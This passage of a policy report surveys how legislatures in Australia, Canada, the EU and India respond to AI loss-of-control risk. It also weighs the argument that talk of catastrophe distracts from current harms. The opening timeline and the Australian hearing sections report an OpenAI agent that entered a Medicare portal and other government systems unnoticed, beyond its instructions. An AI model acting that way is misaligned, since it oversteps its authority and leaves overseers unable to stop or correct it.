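| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia's public address for security tip-offs | 10 September | 83 |
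| Services Australia's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | About 19 September | 92 |

For most of the first 54 days, OpenAI probably did not know about the incident, since it was going through billions of training and evaluation runs. The next 29 days of delay are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew by then that its agent had entered a government server. It eventually sent the news at 2:42 in the morning to an inbox that staff checked once a day. The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days. Its cybersecurity staff had to check that the warning was genuine, but they could have told the prime minister's office that they were checking.

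### The hearing of 6 October

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before the joint committee in Sydney less than two weeks after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public. He began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Sam Altman, the company's head, had declined to come. By the time Kwon appeared, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, including the Medicare portal.

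The committee's chair, Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he was also asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers. He said his colleagues had thought of it as a technical matter to discuss with technical staff, and accepted that this was a mistake.

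OpenAI's answer on privacy was fairly reassuring, because the data was about Medicare spending and the company had found no sign that anyone's medical history had leaked. Its answer on control was much worse. The agent might well have obeyed an instruction to stop, but nobody gave one because nobody was watching closely enough to know it was necessary. OpenAI learned of the agent's actions seven weeks later, so in practice it could not have stopped them. Services Australia could not have intervened either, since it had not noticed an intruder.

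Kwon said OpenAI now monitored models in training in real time, and that an alarm went off if one used the internet in a way it was not allowed to. The week before the hearing, the company had told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. It had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents, meaning agents that did things their users had not intended. It was spending over US$500,000 a day to have AI models search for more incidents in about 50 petabytes of records, which is more than any team of people could read.

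Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. The committee had no way to check whether the search was thorough. Both companies said they would welcome a law requiring them to report incidents. Such a law would change fairly little for them, because they had already begun to report incidents voluntarily.

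Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wrote in The Guardian the next day that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. When Walsh appeared before the committee on 21 October, its deputy chair, the Liberal senator Jonno Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied those questions beforehand (Brookes, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*, 2026). Walsh might have helped, but preparing for a witness is the committee's job, and it could have called experts before it called OpenAI.

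The committee also heard that day from Microsoft and Google executives, and from music and media organisations about copyright. Annabelle Herd of the Australian Recording Industry Association feared that artists would become "roadkill" in a deal with AI companies, which want to train their models on books and songs without permission.

### From the committee's advice to mandatory standards

On 12 October Briskey and Duniam wrote to Albanese with early advice. They proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). They also wanted companies to show new models early to Australia's security agencies as a condition of training them in the country. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which draws on an ABC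 News report, adds that the committee called on the government to monitor the risk of AI helping someone develop biological weapons.

The government replied on 10 November. Albanese said AI companies would have to follow "mandatory" safeguards to operate in Australia (The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). A new regulator would enforce them with what ministers called "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would assess the models. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists six duties. Companies would have to keep their models secure throughout development and use, identify and manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents to the government quickly, publish a safety framework, and adapt when the rules change.

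The joint committee then published its final report, whose 46 recommendations filled in some of the detail. The table compares the committee's advice with the government's plan, using Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) as the source for the final report.

| Subject | What the committee recommended | What the government announced |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Evaluators inside each company with "employee-like access" | Independent evaluation of models |
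| Incident reports | Compulsory, with clear deadlines | Compulsory and rapid, with no deadline yet |
| Early access for security agencies | A condition of training frontier models in Australia | Not among the six duties |
| Use of incident reports against the company | Regulators could not base penalties on certain compulsory reports, but could investigate independently | Not in the plan, though ministers accepted a recommendation to explore protections |
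| Scrutiny by Parliament | A standing committee on AI | Not among the six duties |

Whether evaluators work inside a company matters for loss of control. An evaluator who receives a finished model for two weeks can test what it can do, but one working inside the company might have seen the June agent's activity in internal records long before OpenAI had a product to submit. However, evaluators who spend years alongside a company's engineers may start to see things as they do.

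Protecting companies that report incidents also involves a compromise. If every report could lead to a fine, engineers would have a reason to describe incidents as vaguely as possible, but with too much protection, a company could report something serious and avoid the consequences. The committee tried to address this by letting regulators penalise a company for anything the regulators could establish through their own investigations. In the Medicare case, however, Australian officials might have had nothing to investigate without OpenAI's email.

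Ministers also accepted all 18 recommendations from a separate review by government agencies. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, one is to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply when a model did something harmful and the company that developed it had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said companies should not be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

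Nobody at OpenAI intended the agent to enter the Medicare portal, so an offence that requires intent might not apply. Under the proposed offence, a court would instead ask what precautions the company had taken. It would be easier to judge whether those precautions were reasonable for the June breach than for most cases, because OpenAI introduced real-time monitoring afterwards and a prosecutor could ask why it had not done so before.

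By early December there was still no draft bill, start date or threshold for which companies the rules would cover. The Australian government described frontier AI only as the most sophisticated models at the edge of current technology. It had hoped to introduce legislation by the end of 2026, but Information Age reported on 1 December that the government now expected to do so in 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models.

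The government has not published the agencies' full review, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Richard Marles, the defence minister, said it showed Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". That is hard to reconcile with Kwon's evidence that the breach might have gone unnoticed, though one statistics website is a poor guide to the whole government's defences.

### Canada: witnesses warn of superintelligence

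Canada's government proposed an AI law in 2022. Yoshua Bengio told the House of Commons industry committee in early 2024 that Parliament should act quickly because machines might surpass people. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Evan Solomon, who became minister for AI that May, said the country had been "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and should pay more attention to the economic benefits.

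The Commons ethics committee began a study of AI and its regulation that autumn, though no incident like the Medicare breach had prompted it. On 26 January 2026 its first witness was Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada. He told MPs that companies were competing to build AI smarter than people while admitting that they would not know how to control it (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026).

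He compared this with a nuclear meltdown, from which he said the rest of the world eventually recovers. But if a very capable system came to treat people as an obstacle to the goal it had been given, he said, there was no guarantee that governments could ever regain control. He asked for four things: a Cabinet-level effort on the scale of the response to Covid, Canadian leadership of talks on a treaty, stronger protection at home, including a ban on deepfakes, and public hearings across the country.

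Michael Barrett, a Conservative MP, asked which "specific evidence-based risks" would justify urgent action and how MPs could avoid making policy out of fear. Tessari L'Allié mentioned chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, record levels of scams, and cyberattacks that used AI. He conceded that these did not in themselves justify mobilising the whole government, but said they mattered because of where the technology was heading. He said company heads and other experts thought AI smarter than people was possible in two to five years.

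Tessari L'Allié's answer was candid, but it exposed a weakness in his case. Barrett had asked for evidence of the large danger, and Tessari L'Allié gave him evidence of smaller ones and relied on a forecast to connect the two. The forecast came partly from companies with an interest in making their products sound powerful, but also from engineers who had left them. Barrett did not dismiss the danger, but he said that MPs "might first have to address" the serious problems they already faced. He asked whether Canada should punish people who make deepfakes or put duties on technology companies, and Tessari L'Allié supported both.

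Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois took the opposite approach. Tessari L'Allié had recommended better defences against cyberattacks, drones and biological weapons. Thériault asked whether this was "a losing strategy" if AI kept getting stronger, and whether it would eventually be necessary to stop developing systems more powerful than those defences. Tessari L'Allié said that it would, and that only an international agreement could achieve this. The Bloc as a whole has since been listed as a supporter of ControlAI's statement.

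Thériault then suggested to him that "we're already losing control". Tessari L'Allié agreed, saying he relied on experts inside the AI companies. The evidence available in January 2026 did not support so strong a claim. Developers could not fully predict what their models would do, but they could still withdraw them. The International AI Safety Report, published soon afterwards, judged that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control as the report defined it.

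Two other members were more interested in AI's effects on current users. Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal, thought Canadians could not avoid depending on AI but could make themselves less vulnerable, and asked about data centres under Canadian control. Tessari L'Allié replied that workers were already forgetting how to do tasks that AI did for them. This resembles the passive loss of control that the House of Lords Library described to British peers the same month. Michael Cooper, a Conservative, asked about teenagers and chatbot companions.

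The second part of the meeting covered these subjects together. Étienne Brisson told MPs that chatbots could harm anyone, not just children or especially vulnerable people. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, then began by saying that AI companies "don't know how to control what they're creating", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. His example was ChatGPT reinforcing users' paranoid delusions. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI spoke after him.

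Adler's example can support either side. OpenAI neither intended nor foresaw that ChatGPT would encourage delusions. But when an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT too eager to please, the company withdrew it within days of release, and the model did not resist being replaced. Adler worries that developers will still have trouble predicting how their systems behave when later systems are capable enough to make replacing them difficult.

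### What Canada's minister said in September

The government did not have to answer any of this evidence. A Canadian committee that publishes a report can ask for a formal response within 120 days, but a witness's testimony creates no such obligation. Solomon faced the question of extinction outside Parliament, at an AI conference in Montreal on 16 September 2026, the week after Jacob Coxon's warning about Anthropic and OpenAI.

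Solomon did not answer directly when asked whether AI was an existential risk, according to The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026). He said, "We take all the risks seriously," and added that such warnings were not new. He also said Canada had already taken a lot of action, citing the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which had received C$50 million in the recent national AI strategy. But he described the growing appetite for regulation as a "good thing", a noticeable change from the year before, when he had complained about warnings.

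That day he announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to C$300 million, six times what the strategy gave the safety institute, in safe AI developed by LawZero. Bengio, who had warned Canadian MPs about advanced AI in 2024, founded the non-profit organisation. Its main project, Scientist AI, aims to build a new kind of AI that is trustworthy from the start. If the research succeeds, it could reduce the risk far beyond Canada. In the meantime, the investment does not oblige any company to test a model, report an escaped agent or delay a release.

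Bills on removing deepfakes were already before Canada's Parliament by late November, so the country was making more legislative progress on the problems Barrett wanted to address first.

### How the European Union came to name loss of control

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, regulated AI mainly according to its use. It would have given duties to a company that sold software for sorting job applications, but it had no special rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and national governments were still working on the text. In June 2023, the Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy opposed this that autumn and proposed codes of conduct instead.

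During the negotiations, on 13 September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted that May's one-sentence warning about extinction in her annual address to members of the European Parliament (MEPs). She suggested an international panel of scientists on AI, similar to the one on climate change.

The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have some basic duties, such as documenting how the model works, and developers of models with "systemic risk" would have more. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely as other companies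 build products on the model.

The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, the same threshold that Sanders and Casar later chose for their pause. The Act imposes duties on developers of models above the threshold but doesn't require them to pause. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also apply the duties to a model below the threshold, for instance after a warning from its panel of scientists.

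Loss of control comes up in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, rather than in this definition. The recital mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as well as models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not themselves create duties, so someone had to turn this one into instructions that a company could follow.

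### The duties in the Code of Practice

The Commission gave that task to a group of independent experts, including Bengio. They consulted about 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society, and their Code of Practice appeared in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The chapter also lists possible causes of loss of control, including deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

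For each of these risks, a company that has signed the Code goes through several steps:

1. It works out how the harm could come about, for example by a model copying its own weights to an outside server.
2. It tests whether the model can do the things this would require, normally with help from outside evaluators.
3. It compares the results with levels of risk that it set in advance, leaving a margin for error.
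4. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, or it does not go ahead with the model.
5. It sends a report on the assessment to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market.

In the third step, the company sets its own levels, which is the same weakness that British MPs found in voluntary safety plans. But European officials can now challenge those levels. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had powers that AISI lacks. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

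Companies do not have to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act and show the Commission by other means that it does.

In March 2025, several MEPs who had negotiated the Act objected to a draft of the Code because it made assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. They thought the Act already required companies to deal with both these risks and loss of control, and that the drafters had no authority to make either kind optional, so they did not ask for loss of control to be removed. Under the final version, companies have to consider rights and democracy when they look for further risks, but the four named risks are the only ones they must always assess.

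The Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, counted from when it learns of the model's involvement. If the agent in the Medicare portal had broken into a French health website instead, and OpenAI learned of it on 12 August, the company would have had until 17 August to report it. In the Australian case, OpenAI took until 10 September to do so. The Code would have left OpenAI room to argue that reading a few files on a statistics server was not a serious breach.

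A larger difficulty is that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, which is when the break-ins of 2026 happened. The Code partly makes up for this, since its signatories also agree to assess risks during development. A company could still dispute whether the rules cover an experimental model it never intends to sell. Australia's plan, which would apply to security "across all stages of development and deployment", could close that gap if the eventual law uses similar words.

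### The European Parliament in 2026

The European Parliament's best-known work on AI in 2026 concerned existing harms. In January, MEPs debated sexual deepfakes after the Grok scandal. In March, they adopted their position on amendments to the AI Act, including a ban on nudification tools that the EU later agreed to. They also passed a non-binding resolution on copyright and generative AI that month.

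These proceedings are weak evidence of how worried MEPs were about loss of control. MEPs also speak in committee and put written questions to the Commission, so a researcher would have to check those records before concluding that they had not raised the subject. They had also already legislated on it. Members in London and Washington who wanted binding rules for frontier models had to keep asking for them, while the EU already had rules and the Commission had just received its powers to enforce them. It was not yet clear whether the Commission would use those powers.

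### India: guidelines on control and bills on deepfakes

In April 2023 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that the government was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. That November a faked video of the actor Rashmika Mandanna spread widely online, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke publicly about the danger of deepfakes. Deepfakes were also likely to target politicians at the next election.

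In September 2025 the committee responsible for information technology in India's Parliament recommended labels on AI-generated content and asked the government to consider licensing its creators. In December Shrikant Shinde, an MP from the Shiv Sena party, introduced a private member's bill that would require people to get someone's consent before making a deepfake of them. As in Britain, such bills very rarely become law. The government instead used its existing powers in February 2026 to change the rules for online platforms, requiring labels and faster removal.

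Indian government policy does mention loss of control. The technology ministry's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, published in November 2025, list it as a risk alongside discrimination, threats to national security, and malicious uses such as deepfakes. The ministry recommends human oversight and other safeguards, but concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now because existing laws could deal with many of the risks. The guidelines are voluntary, so a company would not break the law simply by ignoring the advice on human oversight.

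None of this shows whether members of the Lok Sabha or the upper house, the Rajya Sabha, have also asked ministers about AI that people cannot control. The Lok Sabha alone can take up to 250 questions on a sitting day, and ministers answer most of them in writing. A question about superintelligence could easily have received a written reply and no press coverage. Only a search of the full records of both Houses would show whether one exists, and finding none would not prove that members were indifferent.

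### The four compared

| | Forum | Trigger | Main risk named | Resulting measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Joint Select Committee on AI, especially its hearing of 6 October 2026 | An OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal and the delay in reporting it | AI agents acting beyond their instructions and entering outside systems | Plan for mandatory standards and a regulator; no draft bill by early December 2026 |
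| Canada | Commons ethics committee, 26 January 2026 | A general study of AI; in September, warnings from inside the industry | Superintelligence that nobody can control | Money for the AI Safety Institute and LawZero, without new duties on developers |
| European Union | Negotiations on the AI Act, then the drafting of the Code of Practice | The release of ChatGPT during the negotiations | "Systemic risk", which includes loss of control | Binding duties since August 2025; the Commission has had power to enforce them since August 2026 |
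| India | Government guidelines; debate in Parliament not established | For the proposals in Parliament, deepfakes of public figures | Deepfakes in Parliament; loss of control as one of several risks in the guidelines | Voluntary guidelines on AI; binding platform rules on deepfakes |

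## Whether talk of catastrophe takes attention from current harms

About a month after the May 2023 warning about extinction, an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors thought the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted by the philosopher Price in *Big bang, low bar*, 2024).

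*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of this claim, known as the distraction argument. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, saw the warnings as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted to concentrate on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy. The philosopher David Thorstad thought politicians benefited too, because talking about future dangers draws attention away from their failure to deal with present ones.

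A technology executive and legislators have also made this argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved people's full attention. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* says the Lords committee that reported in February 2024 warned against letting exaggerated fears of apocalypse distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The article adds that extinction is mainly a worry of wealthy people in the global North, while countries such as Kenya have already been through misinformation wars.

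Talk of catastrophe might change what the public worries about, what legislators debate or what becomes law. Any one of these can happen without the others. For example, a voter might still be just as worried about deepfakes while her MP spends an afternoon debating superintelligence, and Parliament might still pass a deepfake law the next week.

### What the public worries about

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read five news headlines with short introductory texts, except for a control group that read none. One group read only about existential threats, another about immediate dangers and a third about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences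 in writing would not affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

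The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
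| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people take existential harm more seriously, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently make people care less about immediate harm, and in the first experiment they made people care more about it. In the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

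One result does fit the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would have less impact, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not recur in the third experiment, which deserves more weight because it had more participants and each rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. But the third experiment had no British participants, so it could not have detected an effect that occurred only in Britain.

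*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, overstates the study in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more cautiously in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

The experiments also do not capture the limits on a legislature's time. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a committee that spends its only free morning on superintelligence cannot also spend it on fraud. Participants read five headlines once, whereas some legislators have met campaigners repeatedly. Executives could also gain influence over ministers by talking about extinction, as the Nature editorial warned, without any change in public opinion.

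Warnings of extinction may not be a very effective way to get the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of the researchers work for organisations that want the public to worry more about AI, so they had little reason to understate the effect of dramatic warnings.

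Extinction was also a small part of news coverage, making up about 3.5% of the AI harms counted in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news media around the world. That count predates the agents' break-ins of 2026, which may have raised that share.

An older Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern in opinion articles. It searched leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI, which three readers sorted by main argument. Long-term risk, which included hypothetical dangers as well as threats to human existence, was central to 11 articles, and short-term risk to 31. The other 32 were not mainly about risk. After ChatGPT's release, articles on short-term risk increased more than those on long-term risk.

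With so few articles, a handful of writers could affect the result, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 on long-term risk. Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the study, also co-wrote a February 2023 article whose title means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Other members of the team classified that article to avoid a conflict of interest.

None of the politicians' articles focused on long-term risk. Three were about short-term risk, and most did not focus on risk at all. The articles show what Swedish politicians chose to write for newspapers before the end of 2023, but they don't cover what politicians said in parliament.

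### What legislators talk about

The largest study of parliamentary speech in this area is about AI and work. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches made between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and India.

A search in many languages for terms related to AI and automation found 19,411 speeches. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then identified 5,317 that connected AI with work. It also recorded whether the speaker described a threat or an opportunity and what response they wanted. The researchers did not tell the model which party the speaker belonged to. Its judgement of whether a speech was about AI and work matched a human reader's in 97.8% of 538 speeches. Agreement with a second reader was 85.8% on 190 speeches chosen to be difficult.

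Loss of jobs and income made up 53.1% of what speakers said about threats. Control over workers came next at 19.5%, followed by falling behind in the AI economy and gaps in skills. These percentages are less reliable than the counts of threats and opportunities because they come from software that grouped speech summaries by similarity. Chueri and Törnberg treat the groups only as an aid to interpretation.

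Parties paid similar amounts of attention to the subject of AI and work but described it very differently. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat, while 80% to 86% of those from conservatives, liberals, Christian democrats and the radical right described it as an opportunity. Greens leaned towards threat, and social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally. The radical right's position is surprising because other research has found that workers whose jobs are vulnerable to automation are more likely to support radical-right parties.

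Investment or wider use of AI made up 55.2% of the responses speakers proposed, and regulation or restrictions made up 21.8%. If something is taking attention from AI's harms to workers, enthusiasm for economic growth seems a more likely cause than fear of extinction. Leach reached a similar conclusion about the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024.

The study measures talk about work, so it cannot be used to calculate what share of speeches were about catastrophe. The 14,094 speeches that Gemini set aside would include any about superintelligence that did not mention jobs, along with speeches about deepfakes or fraud. The study also covers only full sittings of lower or single chambers, so it leaves out the House of Lords debates on superintelligence, the US Senate hearings and select committee work, where much of the discussion of loss of control took place.

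Even if all 14,094 speeches had been about catastrophe, they would have made up only 0.9% of the total. Unless the search missed a great many speeches, talk of catastrophe cannot have taken much time from other business in those chambers up to April 2026. But it could have taken up a large part of the much smaller amount of time spent on AI.

The trend over time gives the distraction argument little support. The share of AI speeches about work rose from 18.0% in 2023 to 33.8% in early 2026, while warnings about superintelligence were also spreading. Members could evidently take up another subject during that period, although attention to deepfakes and fraud could have fallen without the study showing it.

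No one appears to have published a count of how often parliamentary speeches mention catastrophic risk. The closest study, *Regulating AI* (2026), compares AI reports by committees in US states with research papers, many of them on how people interact with computers. Misinformation came up in 44% of the committee reports and 46% of the relevant papers. The committees gave significantly less attention than the researchers did to unlikely but very harmful events. These are written reports from state governments, so they are weak evidence about debate in Congress or Westminster.

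A researcher could use Chueri and Törnberg's method to sort the 14,094 remaining speeches into catastrophe, deepfakes, fraud and other subjects, then add speeches from upper houses and committees. This would show whether attention to one subject fell as attention to another rose, but not why.

### What becomes law

Talk of catastrophe has clearly not prevented laws against current harms. The recent criminal laws on sexual deepfakes all came after the extinction warning.

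That order of events does not show whether the warning of catastrophe hindered or helped the laws. Without it, they might have come sooner or been stronger. British ministers were slow to bring the offence of creating sexual deepfakes into force, but there is no evidence that concern about superintelligence caused the delay. The scandals in South Korean schools and over Grok better explain the timing of the laws.

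A proper test would have to separate the effect of the talk from the effect of such scandals. It would need at least:

- a measure of how much each legislature discussed catastrophe before it took up a law on current harms;
- a measure of how quickly it acted and how strong the law was, since a weak law passed late would also count as a law;
- a comparison with similar legislatures that faced the same scandal but talked less about catastrophe;
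- records of displacement, such as a cancelled hearing on fraud or lawyers moved from one bill to another.

The Grok scandal affected many countries at about the same time, so a researcher could check whether those that had debated superintelligence most were slower to respond. The comparison would have to adjust for the laws each country already had, since some had little left to change.

Talk of catastrophe most plausibly displaces attention to current harms where a resource is strictly limited, such as parliamentary time. Private members' bills compete for a few Fridays, so time spent on Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence is unavailable for other members' bills. The effect on funding is harder to trace. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received to work on existential risk as a sign of the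 subject's growing influence on policy. The paper argues that so much concern needs a correspondingly strong argument. But even if that argument is weak, the donor might not otherwise have given the money to victims of fraud.

Swoboda and colleagues recount that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. He said SB 1047 could burden companies in the state and overlooked risks from smaller models. The legislature had passed both kinds of bill, so neither kept the other from passing. This counts against the claim that talk of catastrophe takes attention from current harms, but it is only one state in one year.

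### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues restate the distraction argument as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion that it does distract follows from these premises. The table lists the four effects and summarises what Swoboda and colleagues say about each.

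| Claimed effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes; funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily; investment can also pay for work on current problems |
| Technology executives dominate policy discussions and call for self-regulation | Partly; academics and civil society also take part | Probably not; executives have long been influential in other industries | It could, but companies resist regulation anyway |
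| AI companies frame the debate around future risks | Little evidence; Google, for example, publicly acknowledged biased images from its Gemini model | Probably not; OpenAI allegedly tried to stop staff from reporting risks at all | It could, if companies played down current harms |
| Political leaders concentrate on bills about future AI | Mostly not; President Biden's order also covered fraud and bias | The evidence is against it; Newsom vetoed SB 1047 | It could, if rules applied only to future systems |

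They also reject the second premise as a general rule, because more attention to one risk does not always mean less for another. Setting up a regulator to deal with one risk could make it easier to deal with the other. But they accept that there may be trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data could help people who face discrimination but do little to prevent an existential catastrophe.

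The paper rightly examines whether talk of existential risk causes each effect, a question that critics often skip. But its evidence is thin, consisting mostly of American examples from 2024 and earlier, and a lack of evidence for a cause does not show that there is none. Risto Uuk, one of the lead authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. This does not make the reasoning wrong, but readers may want to look for examples the paper leaves out.

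The fourth effect is also easier to find now than when they wrote. By September 2026, members of Parliament and Congress had proposed several bills on superintelligence and loss of control, but none had become law by the midterm elections.

### The opposite charge

Some people complain of the reverse, that attention to current harms draws attention away from catastrophe. Their main argument comes from Price's reply to the Nature editorial. He holds that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it, a principle he calls "big bang, low bar".

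Price gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold could affect its seals. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. For AI that threatened the whole human species, Price suggests a much stricter limit, with the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude maximum.

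Anyone setting the danger aside would therefore have to be almost certain that it was not real. Price thinks the editors of Nature could not possibly have had the expertise to be that certain. He argues that governance has to deal with both this danger and current harms.

One objection is that, by this reasoning, a terrible enough story could justify almost any precaution, however improbable the story was. Price answers that people should rely on experts to judge which dangers are credible, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. But those probabilities are largely matters of judgement. Even if he is right, the principle gives a legislature a reason to investigate the danger but does not determine how many hearings to hold or what to give up for them.

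Current harms sometimes seem to come first, as they did for the Canadian MP Michael Barrett when a witness warned his committee about superintelligence. The small share of news coverage about extinction also suggests this. But editors and legislators may find the danger implausible, in which case they would not give it more time even if deepfakes disappeared. A small share of attention does not show what caused it, which is also a problem for the distraction argument.

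The two complaints depend partly on a disagreement about the future. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and causation rather than values. Yann LeCun, who considers the danger overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who believes that permanent control of superintelligence is effectively impossible, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They differ on how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

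People who share LeCun's forecast will tend to see an afternoon of debate on superintelligence as wasted, while those who share Yampolskiy's will think it far too little. Better evidence about AI could therefore narrow the dispute more than further argument about priorities. Unlike podcast guests, however, members of a parliament also have to answer to constituents who have already lost money to fraud.

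### How specialists rank the risks

The 272 experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues did not sort AI's risks neatly into present and future. The table gives the five risks they considered most severe if no further AI-specific measures are taken.

| Risk | Average severity out of 5 | Chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
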